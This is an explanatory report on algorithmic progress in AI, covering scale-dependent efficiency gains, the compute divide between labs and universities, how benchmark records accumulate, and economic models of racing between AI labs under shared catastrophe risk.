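Large experiments are hard to replace if small ones give misleading results. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues report evidence that small experiments can mislead. They trained small transformers with and without later improvements, such as newer ways to represent the order of words. Most changes saved less than half the compute. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the compute budget.

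They fitted a curve to each design. In these formulas, C is the number of training operations and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove:

Transformer error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Setting the two errors equal gives the budget at which a transformer matches a given LSTM.

| Operations used by the LSTM | Operations a transformer needs for the same error | Saving |
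|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 | About 7-fold |
| 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^17 | About 49-fold |
| 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^19 | About 340-fold |

The method is the same in every row, but the saving nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute budget grows tenfold. A small lab and a large lab that both switch from LSTMs to transformers will therefore measure very different amounts of algorithmic progress.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2023. Their latest version accounts for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, about half the figure that Tadepalli cites. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Both factors depend on scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the gain when counted in doublings. At a compute budget of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only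 about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a typical decade.

This creates a problem for models that describe the field's methods with a single number. Modern transformers trained with ever more compute appear to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over a simpler kind of transformer stays constant at twofold. A community model needs to make each lab's efficiency depend on its compute as well as its methods.

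The largest savings are extrapolations. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the study applies its LSTM experiments to compute budgets about five orders of magnitude larger than any they tested. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent, while keeping the curves matched to the experiments at 10^16 operations, moves the total gain from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. The scale-dependent methods account for most of the gain throughout that range, so their importance is better established than the size of the total.

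The pattern also seems to extend beyond transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues count them as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which their advantage grows with compute, to sevenfold in one and twentyfold in the other. Some data improvements instead help less as compute grows. Careful filtering helps small models, but one paper that Forethought cites found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han suspect that the better datasets in their experiment would also help large models less. Shared datasets may therefore help researchers with small budgets most, while new architectures mainly benefit labs with large ones.

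Researchers without large budgets may also overlook a scale-dependent method, because one that saves only 5 percent of the compute in a small test could be far more valuable in a large model. This was not true of the transformer, because the curves above already imply an almost fiftyfold saving at 10^19 operations, which is less than its inventors used in total. Forethought adds that growing budgets make scale-dependent methods easier to find, because even a badly built transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM. If so, well-funded labs need less skill to make some of the most valuable discoveries.

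### The compute divide

Concern that universities were losing access to the equipment needed for AI research predates ChatGPT. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called the gap in access to computing power between large firms and less prestigious universities the "compute divide". GPUs had become standard equipment for AI research soon after a program trained on them unexpectedly won a major image recognition contest in 2012. Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, and used the conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group would have published without this change.

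Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than expected, and universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. However, besides their advantage in compute, the firms had private datasets and could pay more. Between 2004 and 2018, large firms hired 180 faculty members away from North American universities. The study's evidence for the role of compute comes from the papers' topics and is less direct than its evidence that the groups diverged.

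The amounts of compute have changed greatly since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading labs used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Lab | Median estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
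| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

These totals include the chips that serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025 and the rest to serve customers, which suggests that it had the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s for R&D.

A typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time in 2024, according to a survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). Most respondents (85 percent) had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of that year's notable AI models, and Epoch AI found none from academia.

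Public programmes provide some shared capacity. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But from 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive US universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on national research systems, so these programmes have not closed the gap between universities either.

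The divide is much smaller in citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 with usable hardware data, the fifth with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90 percent of computing capacity each year but only 27 to 32 percent of citations. After adjusting for factors such as topic and year, Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

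This is good evidence that researchers with a few GPUs still produce work that others use. It is weaker evidence of their contribution to the frontier, because citations come mostly from researchers who publish, many of whom also have small budgets. A method that helps only in very large training runs could be extremely valuable to a leading lab and still attract few citations.

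## How competition on benchmarks produces records

Benchmark records measure a group's contribution to the frontier more directly than citations do, since each record has a score, a date and usually a paper that names the people behind it. They also show how groups with no formal connection can advance the same frontier, because every group can see the score it has to beat and often the method that produced it.

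### How a public benchmark works

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the basic procedure. A benchmark's creators split a collection of examples into a training set and a test set. Anyone may use the training set however they like. Competing groups then run their finished models on the test set, and the scores determine the ranking.

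A shared benchmark allows groups to build on each other's work without coordinating. Suppose group A reaches 80 percent accuracy and publishes its code. Group B runs the code, changes one part and gets 81 percent, so it has a record and knows what caused it. Group C has never spoken to either group, but it can see from the scores that it should start from B's version. Without the benchmark, C would have to rebuild both methods and compare them itself.

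Image recognition researchers competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for nearly a decade. Software developed for it made each new entry easier to produce. Developers often first tested designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, and tried only the promising designs on ImageNet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10.

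A record from the ImageNet period is good evidence that one method was better than another, and weaker evidence of how well either would work elsewhere. Statistical theory gives a reason to distrust such records. If thousands of groups adjust their models to the same test set, the winner may just be the model that best fits its quirks. Textbooks therefore recommend keeping the test set locked away, but AI researchers publish theirs online. A model's accuracy on one dataset does not carry over to another, though the rankings were surprisingly stable. When researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images made as unlike ImageNet as possible, and trained the main designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

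Language models have made records harder to interpret. They train on huge amounts of web text, so a high score may mean only that a model has seen similar questions before. The institute addresses this by training every model on the same task-specific data just before comparing them. Many benchmarks now also combine scores from many tasks into one ranking. On some of these, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones, including which ranks first, even though the strongest models themselves have not changed.

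### Which groups set records

Most studies of benchmark records have used Papers With Code, a free website that collected papers, software and results. The site held more than 120,000 papers and 2,500 leaderboards, according to Mishra and colleagues' 2020 report on a workshop where its co-founder, Robert Stojnic, presented it. Software gathered the papers and code, but people did much of the labelling of tasks and datasets.

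Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, used the site to study which kinds of groups set records. They matched about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks to their research papers. They then grouped researchers and institutions into communities based on the links between them, including links other than co-authorship.

A community in this sense is much narrower than the whole research community. Network researchers usually mean a group whose members have more links with each other than with outsiders. *Case studies in network community detection* (2017) points out that this definition depends only on the links, not on what the members have in common. A university and a company can therefore belong to the same community. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite a well-known 2004 method by Clauset, Newman and Moore for finding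 such groups in very large networks.

Communities were more likely to set records if they persisted, spanned several institutions and included both universities and companies. The successful ones mostly brought together American or Asian universities and technology giants such as Google or Facebook. AI Watch's *AI research* (2021), a European Commission summary of the study, adds that including a technology giant made a community more likely to beat the existing record.

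This correlation has at least two plausible explanations besides the benefits of collaboration. Large companies had more compute and private data than most universities. Persistent groups also submit more entries. If every entry had a 5 percent chance of setting a record, a group with 20 entries would expect one record and a group with two would expect 0.1, even if both were equally good at research. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that their results cannot be extrapolated beyond the 25 benchmarks they chose.

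### Saturation and bursts

AI Watch describes a cycle in which researchers introduce a benchmark, solve it and replace it with a harder one. In a later version of *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language processing. Only about half had results from three or more dates, so many of them never attracted real competition.

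Ott and colleagues took 654 benchmarks with longer histories and used a clustering algorithm to sort their frontier curves by shape. Some benchmarks have several measures of performance, so there were 1,079 curves.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little or none | 378 | 35% |
| Little growth, then a sudden burst | 241 | 22% |

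A curve may be flat because researchers lack a method that improves the score, or because they have lost interest in the benchmark. The benchmark may also be saturated, meaning that scores are close to the highest possible value, which can be below 100 percent because some test sets contain wrong answers. Mickel, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that saturation is still a problem for newer benchmarks, which quickly stop distinguishing between models.

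To compare gains across benchmarks with different scales, Ott and colleagues divided each gain by the total improvement between the first and last records:

Relative improvement = (new record − previous record) ÷ (last record − first record)

If successive records are 50, 55, 56 and 66, the total improvement is 16 points. The three gains make up 31, 6 and 63 percent of it. These shares are provisional, because a later record of 82 would halve all of them.

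Relative improvements in language processing were modest until 2018, and large ones clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. From 2019 onwards, many language benchmarks had no new records. Progress in computer vision followed no simple pattern.

Some bursts probably started with work on other tasks. Researchers adapted convolutional networks, a design from computer vision, to classify text, and later adapted transformers, a design from language processing, to images. These methods spread between groups competing on different benchmarks, so in a model of only one benchmark and its competitors, the resulting burst would be an external shock.

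Leaderboards may also attract competitors. Ott and colleagues compared 20 widely used datasets with 20 little-used ones, all with first results in 2018. Seven of the widely used datasets and none of the little-used ones had their own public leaderboard. The sample is small, and the creators of a leaderboard may also put more work into the dataset itself, which could also explain its popularity. Researchers' use of datasets was very uneven overall, and Koch, Denton and colleagues found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that it became more concentrated between 2015 and 2020.

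### Gaps in the data

Papers With Code missed many records. Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and read 365 of the papers that cited them. Fourteen reported a record at the time, which suggests that about 291 of all the papers that introduced or cited the datasets did so. Papers With Code listed 95, or about a third. Since the estimate depends on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be from a fifth to a half.

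An earlier analysis found that most of the missing papers had few citations. Even so, gaps can distort the pattern of progress. If four papers each raise a score by 2 points and the site lists only the last, the data show a long pause followed by a jump of 8 points. Some apparent bursts may therefore have been steady progress that the site recorded incompletely.

Meta, which had bought the site in December 2019, closed it without notice in late July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). By then it had 9,327 leaderboards. The old address began redirecting to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Volunteers saved the site's data on GitHub and Hugging Face, but neither archive includes results from after July 2025, according to Coursera's *Papers with Code*.

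In May 2026, a Hugging Face employee launched a new site under the PapersWithCode name. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported that it had about 3,000 evaluation results after its first week. He is adding results gradually, starting with models that Hugging Face's software supports. Researchers can still use the original site's archives to study how past records arose, but they have no equally broad, continuous series for the period after those archives end.

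### Nine sets of records

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed mathematical account of how records accumulate. Yin and Wang collected over 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, in fields from superconductors to motor racing. Every task had a clear measure of performance, so they could mark each attempt that beat all earlier ones.

| Field | Source | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
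|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | Reaxys database | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | Protein Data Bank | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| Artificial intelligence | Papers With Code | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Computational biomedicine | DREAM Challenges | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science | Kaggle | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science | TopCoder | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Theoretical computer science | Matlab programming contests | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
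| Formula 1 racing | Speeds by circuit, 1996 to 2024 | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel building | Laboratory experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

Performance meant something different in each field. For superconductors, it was the temperature below which a material conducts without resistance. For proteins, it was how well a proposed structure fits the experimental data. In the wheel experiments, people worked in chains, each trying to improve a physical wheel design passed down from earlier participants.

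Yin and Wang found three regularities in all nine datasets. They measured time in attempts, so a wait of 50 means the next record came 50 attempts later.

The distribution of waiting times between records is heavy-tailed, so very long waits are much more frequent than they would be if every attempt had the same chance of success. The probability of a wait of a given length falls roughly as a power of that length, with an exponent between 2 and 3. With an exponent of 2, a wait of exactly 500 attempts is a hundredth as likely as one of exactly 50. Most attempts therefore take place during a few long periods without a record.

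Later attempts are less likely to set a record, but the probability falls much more slowly than it would if people were guessing at random. The number of records grows more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts.

**Records cluster in time.** The longer a task has gone without a record, the longer the next one usually takes, while several records in quick succession tend to be followed by more. As a result, the number of records varies much more between tasks than it would if each record arrived independently.

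### Two older predictions

Two simpler models explain why the middle course between logarithmic and proportional growth is interesting. In the random-search model, all attempts are independent draws from the same distribution. After n attempts, the latest is as likely as any other to be the best, so its chance of being a record is 1/n. The expected number of records is the sum of these chances:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n

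Here ln is the natural logarithm. Random search produces long waits, but it gives too few records, and the time since the last record does not help predict the next one.

In models of cumulative imitation, people copy the best solution so far and try to improve it, with the same chance of success each time. If this chance is 5 percent, 1,000 attempts give about 50 records and 10,000 give about 500. The number of records grows in proportion to the number of attempts, which is too fast, and the waits between records are too short and regular.

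Both models treat all attempts as the same kind, whereas Yin and Wang's model allows some attempts to start from scratch and others to refine the current leader.

### Radical resets and incremental refinements

In the model, every solution consists of a very large number of components, each with its own score. The components of an AI system might include its architecture, its training data and the schedule for adjusting its parameters. A solution's overall performance is a weighted sum of its component scores.

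Each attempt is either a radical reset, with probability p_r, or an incremental refinement, with probability p_i = 1 − p_r. A radical reset replaces all components with new random versions. In an incremental refinement, the innovator replaces one component of the leading solution with a random new version. Successive refinements replace the same component until the result is better, then move on to another.

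The predicted number of records follows from a few steps. Consider refinements alone, starting with a component that nobody has yet tried to improve:

1. The leading solution already has one version of the component, which is itself a random draw. A new draw has a 1/2 chance of being better.
2. If it fails, the third draw has a 1/3 chance of being the best of the three. If that fails too, the next has a 1/4 chance, and so on.
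3. The chance of failing w times in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × w/(w + 1), which simplifies to 1/(w + 1).
4. Adding these chances for every w from 0 upwards gives the average wait, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which has no limit. But a wait that ends within the first n attempts cannot be longer than n, so the sum stops there and comes to about ln n.
5. If records are about ln n attempts apart, n attempts produce about n/ln n records.

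Radical resets add far fewer. Yin and Wang assume that differences between resets are larger than all the accumulated refinements, so a reset mainly has to beat earlier resets. It is then in the same position as an attempt in the random-search model, and resets contribute only about ln n records. Weighting the two kinds of attempt gives:

Expected records ≈ p_i × n/ln n + (1 − p_i) × ln n

For large n, the refinement term dominates unless p_i is zero. The table compares its growth with the older predictions, leaving out constant factors.

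| Model | Growth in records | At n = 1,000 | At n = 10,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | ln n | 7 | 9 | 1.3-fold |
| Resets and refinements | n/ln n | 145 | 1,086 | 7.5-fold |
| Cumulative imitation | n | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10-fold |

The last column is the best comparison because the constant factors affect the other numbers. Cumulative imitation gives 1,000 records in 1,000 attempts only if every attempt succeeds. The new model gives about 145 if all attempts are refinements, 76 if half are and 21 if a tenth are. The count depends heavily on p_i. Yin and Wang emphasise that their main predictions do not depend on p_i, which is true of how fast the count grows as attempts accumulate.

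The same reasoning explains the clustering. Let Q be the number of attempts since the last record. For there to be no record in the next w attempts, all resets and all refinements among them have to fail:

Chance of no record in the next w attempts ≈ n/(n + w) × Q/(Q + w)

Suppose a task has had 1,000 attempts and the last record came 50 attempts ago. The chance of another 50 attempts without a record is about 0.95 × 0.5, or 48 percent. If the last record came only five attempts ago, the chance is about 9 percent, because a recent record means people are probably working on a component with plenty of room for improvement. A long wait means the current version is already hard to beat. When the wait w is small compared with the number of attempts n, only the refinement part of the formula matters much, and the distribution of waits has an exponent of 2. When w is about as large as n, both parts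 matter and the exponent approaches 3.

Clustering also makes the total number of records hard to predict. With refinements alone, the model's variance after n attempts is about n²/(ln n)³. For 1,000 attempts, this gives a standard deviation of about 55 around an expected 145 records. If records arrived independently, the standard deviation would be at most 12. Two tasks with the same rules could therefore have very different histories by chance.

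### What the model assumes about the field

The fit across such different fields is strong evidence for some mixture of fresh starts and cumulative refinement, but much weaker evidence that progress requires many separate actors. The basic model consists of a sequence of attempts and one leading solution that every refiner can use, with no labs or teams, so a single inventor who followed the same rules would produce the same three regularities.

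The supply of components also has to be practically endless. If a solution had only ten components and people divided 1,000 refinements evenly among them, they would make about 42 improvements. Ten times as many attempts would raise this to only about 65, because even the best component would be getting close to its maximum. This is closer to the logarithmic prediction. Benchmarks have a highest possible score, and the flattened curves in Ott and colleagues' data suggest that results on many of them get close to it. The model may therefore describe a benchmark's active years, or a field that keeps replacing old benchmarks with new ones, better than it describes a benchmark's whole life.

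### Tests of access to the leading solution

The model becomes a community model once it distinguishes people who can see the leading solution from people who cannot. Everyone can refine a public solution, but if it is secret, outsiders must improve their own weaker solutions or try a radical reset. Yin and Wang therefore predicted that openness would produce more records and that secrecy would give the current leader a growing advantage.

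They tested the effect of openness on programming contests in which participants looked for good approximate solutions to NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. In the early contests, participants could see each other's programs throughout. The organisers later switched to a mixed format that kept programs hidden for the first two days and then revealed them.

Yin and Wang compared the hidden phase of the mixed contests with the same stage of the fully open contests, then compared the two phases within the mixed contests. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases over the same interval.

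The comparison within contests is useful because the problem and most conditions stay the same. The chance of a record normally falls as a contest goes on, so a rise after the programs become visible is hard to explain without openness. But some of the rise could be temporary, because participants begin the open phase with two days of each other's unseen ideas to combine. The comparison with fully open contests avoids that problem, although those contests took place earlier and may have attracted different people. There were only 19 contests, so the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than the ratio of 2.3.

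To study the leader's advantage, Yin and Wang used data-science contests in which participants could not see each other's solutions, so only the record holder had access to the leading one. They separated the record holder's attempts from everyone else's. In their model, someone with access to the leading solution has a chance of about 1/ln n of setting a record on the nth attempt, while the chance for others falls as 1/n. Between the 100th and the 1,000th attempt, the chance should fall by a third for the record holder and by 90 percent for everyone else.

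The data showed a similar difference. The rate among other participants fell almost in proportion to 1/n, while the rate among record holders stayed nearly constant over a wide range. Yin and Wang attribute the gap to access, but record holders are probably also more skilled and more persistent than the average participant, and would set more records even if everyone had the same access. The contests that switched from hidden to open are better evidence of the effect of access, because the same participants worked under both conditions.

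Yin and Wang suggest the same difference should exist between open and closed AI development. Groups that share code or weights should together set more records than they would if they worked in secret, while a lab that keeps the best model to itself should find it easier to stay ahead. This assumes all else is equal, but openness might also change how much a lab is willing to invest.

Contests and AI labs differ in other important ways. A contestant who sees the winning program can copy and edit it immediately. A small research group that reads about a new training method may not have enough chips to use it at full scale, so it has access to the idea but not to the leading solution. Secrecy among AI companies is also less complete than in the hidden contests, because companies sell access to their models and outsiders can study the outputs. The contests support the claim that access affects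 the rate of records, but the factor of 2.3 should not be applied to AI companies.

### Attempts, time and the size of gains

AI benchmarks provide about 0.15 percent of the attempts in Yin and Wang's data, and Kaggle provides 85 percent. The average AI task has 27 attempts, for which the growth formulas give about 3 records under random search and 8 under resets and refinements. Unknown constant factors could easily make the two hard to tell apart. Some AI tasks have much longer histories, but the regularities are easier to establish in Kaggle contests and Formula 1.

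In the AI data, each attempt is a published result. A lab that trains 50 models and publishes the best one adds one attempt, while a Kaggle contestant who submits 50 versions adds 50. Published results are more likely to be records than ordinary experiments are, so counting only published results understates how much work each record takes.

The formula also counts attempts rather than years, so predicting records per year depends on how many attempts people make each year. Suppose a field has made 1,000 attempts and the total doubles every year. With refinements alone, the model predicts about 118 new records in the next year and 219 in the year after, even though later attempts are less likely to succeed. If people made the same number of new attempts every year, the number of new records per year would slowly fall. Researchers therefore need to combine the formula with a model of research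 effort and of the compute that each attempt requires.

The predictions depend only on which attempts beat earlier ones, not on the margin. This is partly why the same formula can describe both superconductors and racing cars, but it also means that a gain of 0.1 points counts as much as a gain of 10. In an open contest, many of the extra records may be tiny changes to the leader's program. A closed field could set fewer than half as many records and still progress faster if its gains were three times as large. Researchers could measure the size of each gain using Ott and colleagues' relative improvements and the archives of Papers With Code, which contain the necessary scores for AI benchmarks up to July 2025.

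## How rivalry between labs changes the speed of research

The number of records a field sets depends on how many attempts researchers make, and rivalry affects how much labs spend on those attempts. Economists have studied this effect since the late 1970s in models of patent races, in which several firms work on the same invention and the first to succeed gets the patent.

### Why a prize for arriving first raises effort

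Glenn Loury published an early model in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a similar one in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980). In these models, a firm that spends more on research gets a higher success rate, a. A rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years. If the prize is worth V and the yearly discount rate is r, then:

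Expected prize for one firm = V × (its own a) ÷ (r + the sum of all firms' a)

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of $10 billion, r is 5 percent, and each lab starts with a rate of 0.5.

| | Lab A's expected prize | Lab B's expected prize | Average wait for the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs at 0.5 | $4.76 billion | $4.76 billion | 12 months |
| Lab A doubles its rate | $6.45 billion | $3.23 billion | 8 months |
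| Both labs double their rates | $4.88 billion | $4.88 billion | 6 months |

If doubling the rate costs $1 billion, lab A gains by doing it, mostly at lab B's expense. Lab B then gains by doing the same. In the end, each lab pays $1 billion to raise its expected prize by $0.12 billion. The public gets the invention six months sooner, which could be worth more than the labs lose, but both labs have paid for research that only one needed to complete.

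Economists disagreed early on about whether each firm spends more or less on research when it has more rivals. In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start, and each spends less when there are more rivals, although the invention still arrives sooner on average. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) assumed instead that firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins, and found that each firm spends more when there are more rivals. AI labs fit both models to some extent, since they have already paid for the data centres they own but can still cut spending on salaries and rented compute.

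In some models of research races, a firm that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday, so there is no leader or laggard. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert and colleagues, models firms that build up progress and watch each other. If a laggard has no way to overtake, even a small lead can make it give up, since it would pay for research and still lose. The leader can then slow down. A laggard has a reason to stay in the race if firms learn of each other's progress late or if a lucky discovery can put it ahead.

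In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers added luck to every step of the race. In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. A community model that includes rivalry therefore needs to include how far apart the labs are, as well as how many there are. It also needs a value for coming second, because an AI lab that loses the lead can still sell its AI models, so it has less reason to quit than the loser of a patent race.

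### Three labs, one prize and a shared danger

Unlike ordinary patent races, AI races are usually modeled with a risk that the research itself could cause a disaster that ruins every competitor. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan uses such a model to estimate how much faster labs develop AI when they compete.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses one share of its compute for capability research and keeps it throughout. Safety research gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs choose. With Gan's numbers, a lab that devotes x percent of its compute to capability research finishes after T months, where:

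2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

With a 50 percent share, T is 18 months. Cutting the share to 25 percent adds only about four months, partly because a slower lab does more of its research later, when it has more compute.

The danger rises with capability and the speed of advance, and falls as safety researchers learn more. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. Delay therefore means that labs know more when they reach each stage, but also that they spend longer exposed to its risks.

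In this model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. Otherwise, each lab keeps a basic stake in its business, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth three times that stake. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning the prize against that rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) is 0.075. With three labs, one that arrives a year before two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if they all arrive together.

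A lab decides whether to slow down by comparing the two sides of one more month of delay:

1. Arriving a month later costs 0.25 percent of the lab's expected payoff through discounting.
2. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs another 2.5 percent. The total cost is 2.75 percent.
3. The lab produces only a third of the industry's danger, so its delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three labs would remove.
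4. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. (The cumulative hazard, H, is the total danger over the period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).)

Under a common rule that gives every lab the same research share, the labs all arrive together, so none loses any chance of winning by slowing down, and together they bear all the danger they create. A month of delay then reduces their joint payoff only by the 0.25 percent from discounting. That payoff is highest when they slow down until another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by only that much.

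| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule cuts the research share roughly 800-fold but makes the takeoff period less than four times as long. Compute grows about 2,900-fold over the 69 months, so by the end 0.06 percent of a lab's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start. The result therefore requires investors to keep doubling the labs' compute for almost six years while the labs do very little capability research. Revenue from customers might fund that growth, but the model does not include it.

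### Assumed, fitted and borrowed inputs

The 18-month figure is an input to the model, so only the 69-month figure is a result. Gan took the racing speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the value of κ that makes the model's racing labs behave as they do in the scenario.

| Origin | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Borrowed from the AI Futures Project's scenario | Three companies; an 18-month takeoff at full speed; a 75 percent probability of catastrophe; a fall to 40 percent under a strict safety regime |
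| Assumed | Half of compute for capability research when labs race; 5 percent for safety; compute doubling every six months; the size of the prize; a 3 percent yearly discount rate |
| Fitted | The productivity of safety research; the overall level of danger; κ |

The scenario's strict safety regime involves outside risk assessments and a government cap on risk. Gan models it as a 12-month pause, which is a further assumption.

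The full-speed probability of catastrophe used to fit the model also affects how much of the race the contest for the prize explains. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement under a common rule. But if each lab first starts to count all the danger it creates while still competing for the prize, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total improvement. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. With a full-speed probability of 25 percent instead of 75, its average share is 44 percent, so it is no longer the larger cause.

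If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs in the model choose a 50 percent research share, because the same total danger is packed into less time and hurrying through it becomes safer. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, labs facing a takeoff that would last 12 months at the standard share put 95 percent of their compute into capability research and finish in 9.4 months.

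The fit also fails if the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, because delay would then add so little safety that labs would choose more than 50 percent even without a contest. The paper cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for a catastrophe. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for the model is probably higher. Still, a reader who accepts the surveys has little reason to accept the model's account of why labs race. The fit also fails if the risk remaining after the 12-month pause is above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having capable systems rather than from training new ones.

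### Adding a lab or restraining one

In the basic version of the model, each lab devotes more of its compute to capability research when there are more labs. Two labs devote 11 percent each and take 27.7 months, while four labs devote 95 percent each, the maximum, and take 14.6 months. Each added lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the total danger that each lab creates.

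This version assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, competitive pressure peaks at three labs, but the total probability of catastrophe keeps rising up to five labs, the most Gan tested.

The model also assumes that each new lab brings its own compute, so it does not describe a field in which more companies share a limited supply of chips. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study a fixed pool of resources in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). They find that splitting it among more competitors shifts resources from safety towards speed. The frontier does not necessarily move faster, because each lab also has fewer resources.

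One lab's restraint achieves little in Gan's model. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. Putting 35 percent into the formula above gives a takeoff period of about 20 months, so the frontier arrives roughly two months later. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule. If the prize were smaller, rivals could speed up slightly in response to modest restraint by one lab.

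### What rivals can see

In Gan's model, labs choose their research shares once, so no lab can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's progress does not exceed progress on safety.

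A firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, the frontier moves faster by 1 − g and each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the danger from racing is below that rate, racing is worthwhile even for the two firms together, and they cannot sustain a slower pace. But a firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth, because its rival's progress still lowers its profits. If its rival races, a firm therefore benefits from racing too until the danger exceeds this higher rate.

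In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the danger, 0.9, lies between the two thresholds of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would do better if they kept pace with safety together, but racing is also stable if each expects the other to race. They can stay slow if each expects the other to slow down, under the threat that any cheating will start a permanent race.

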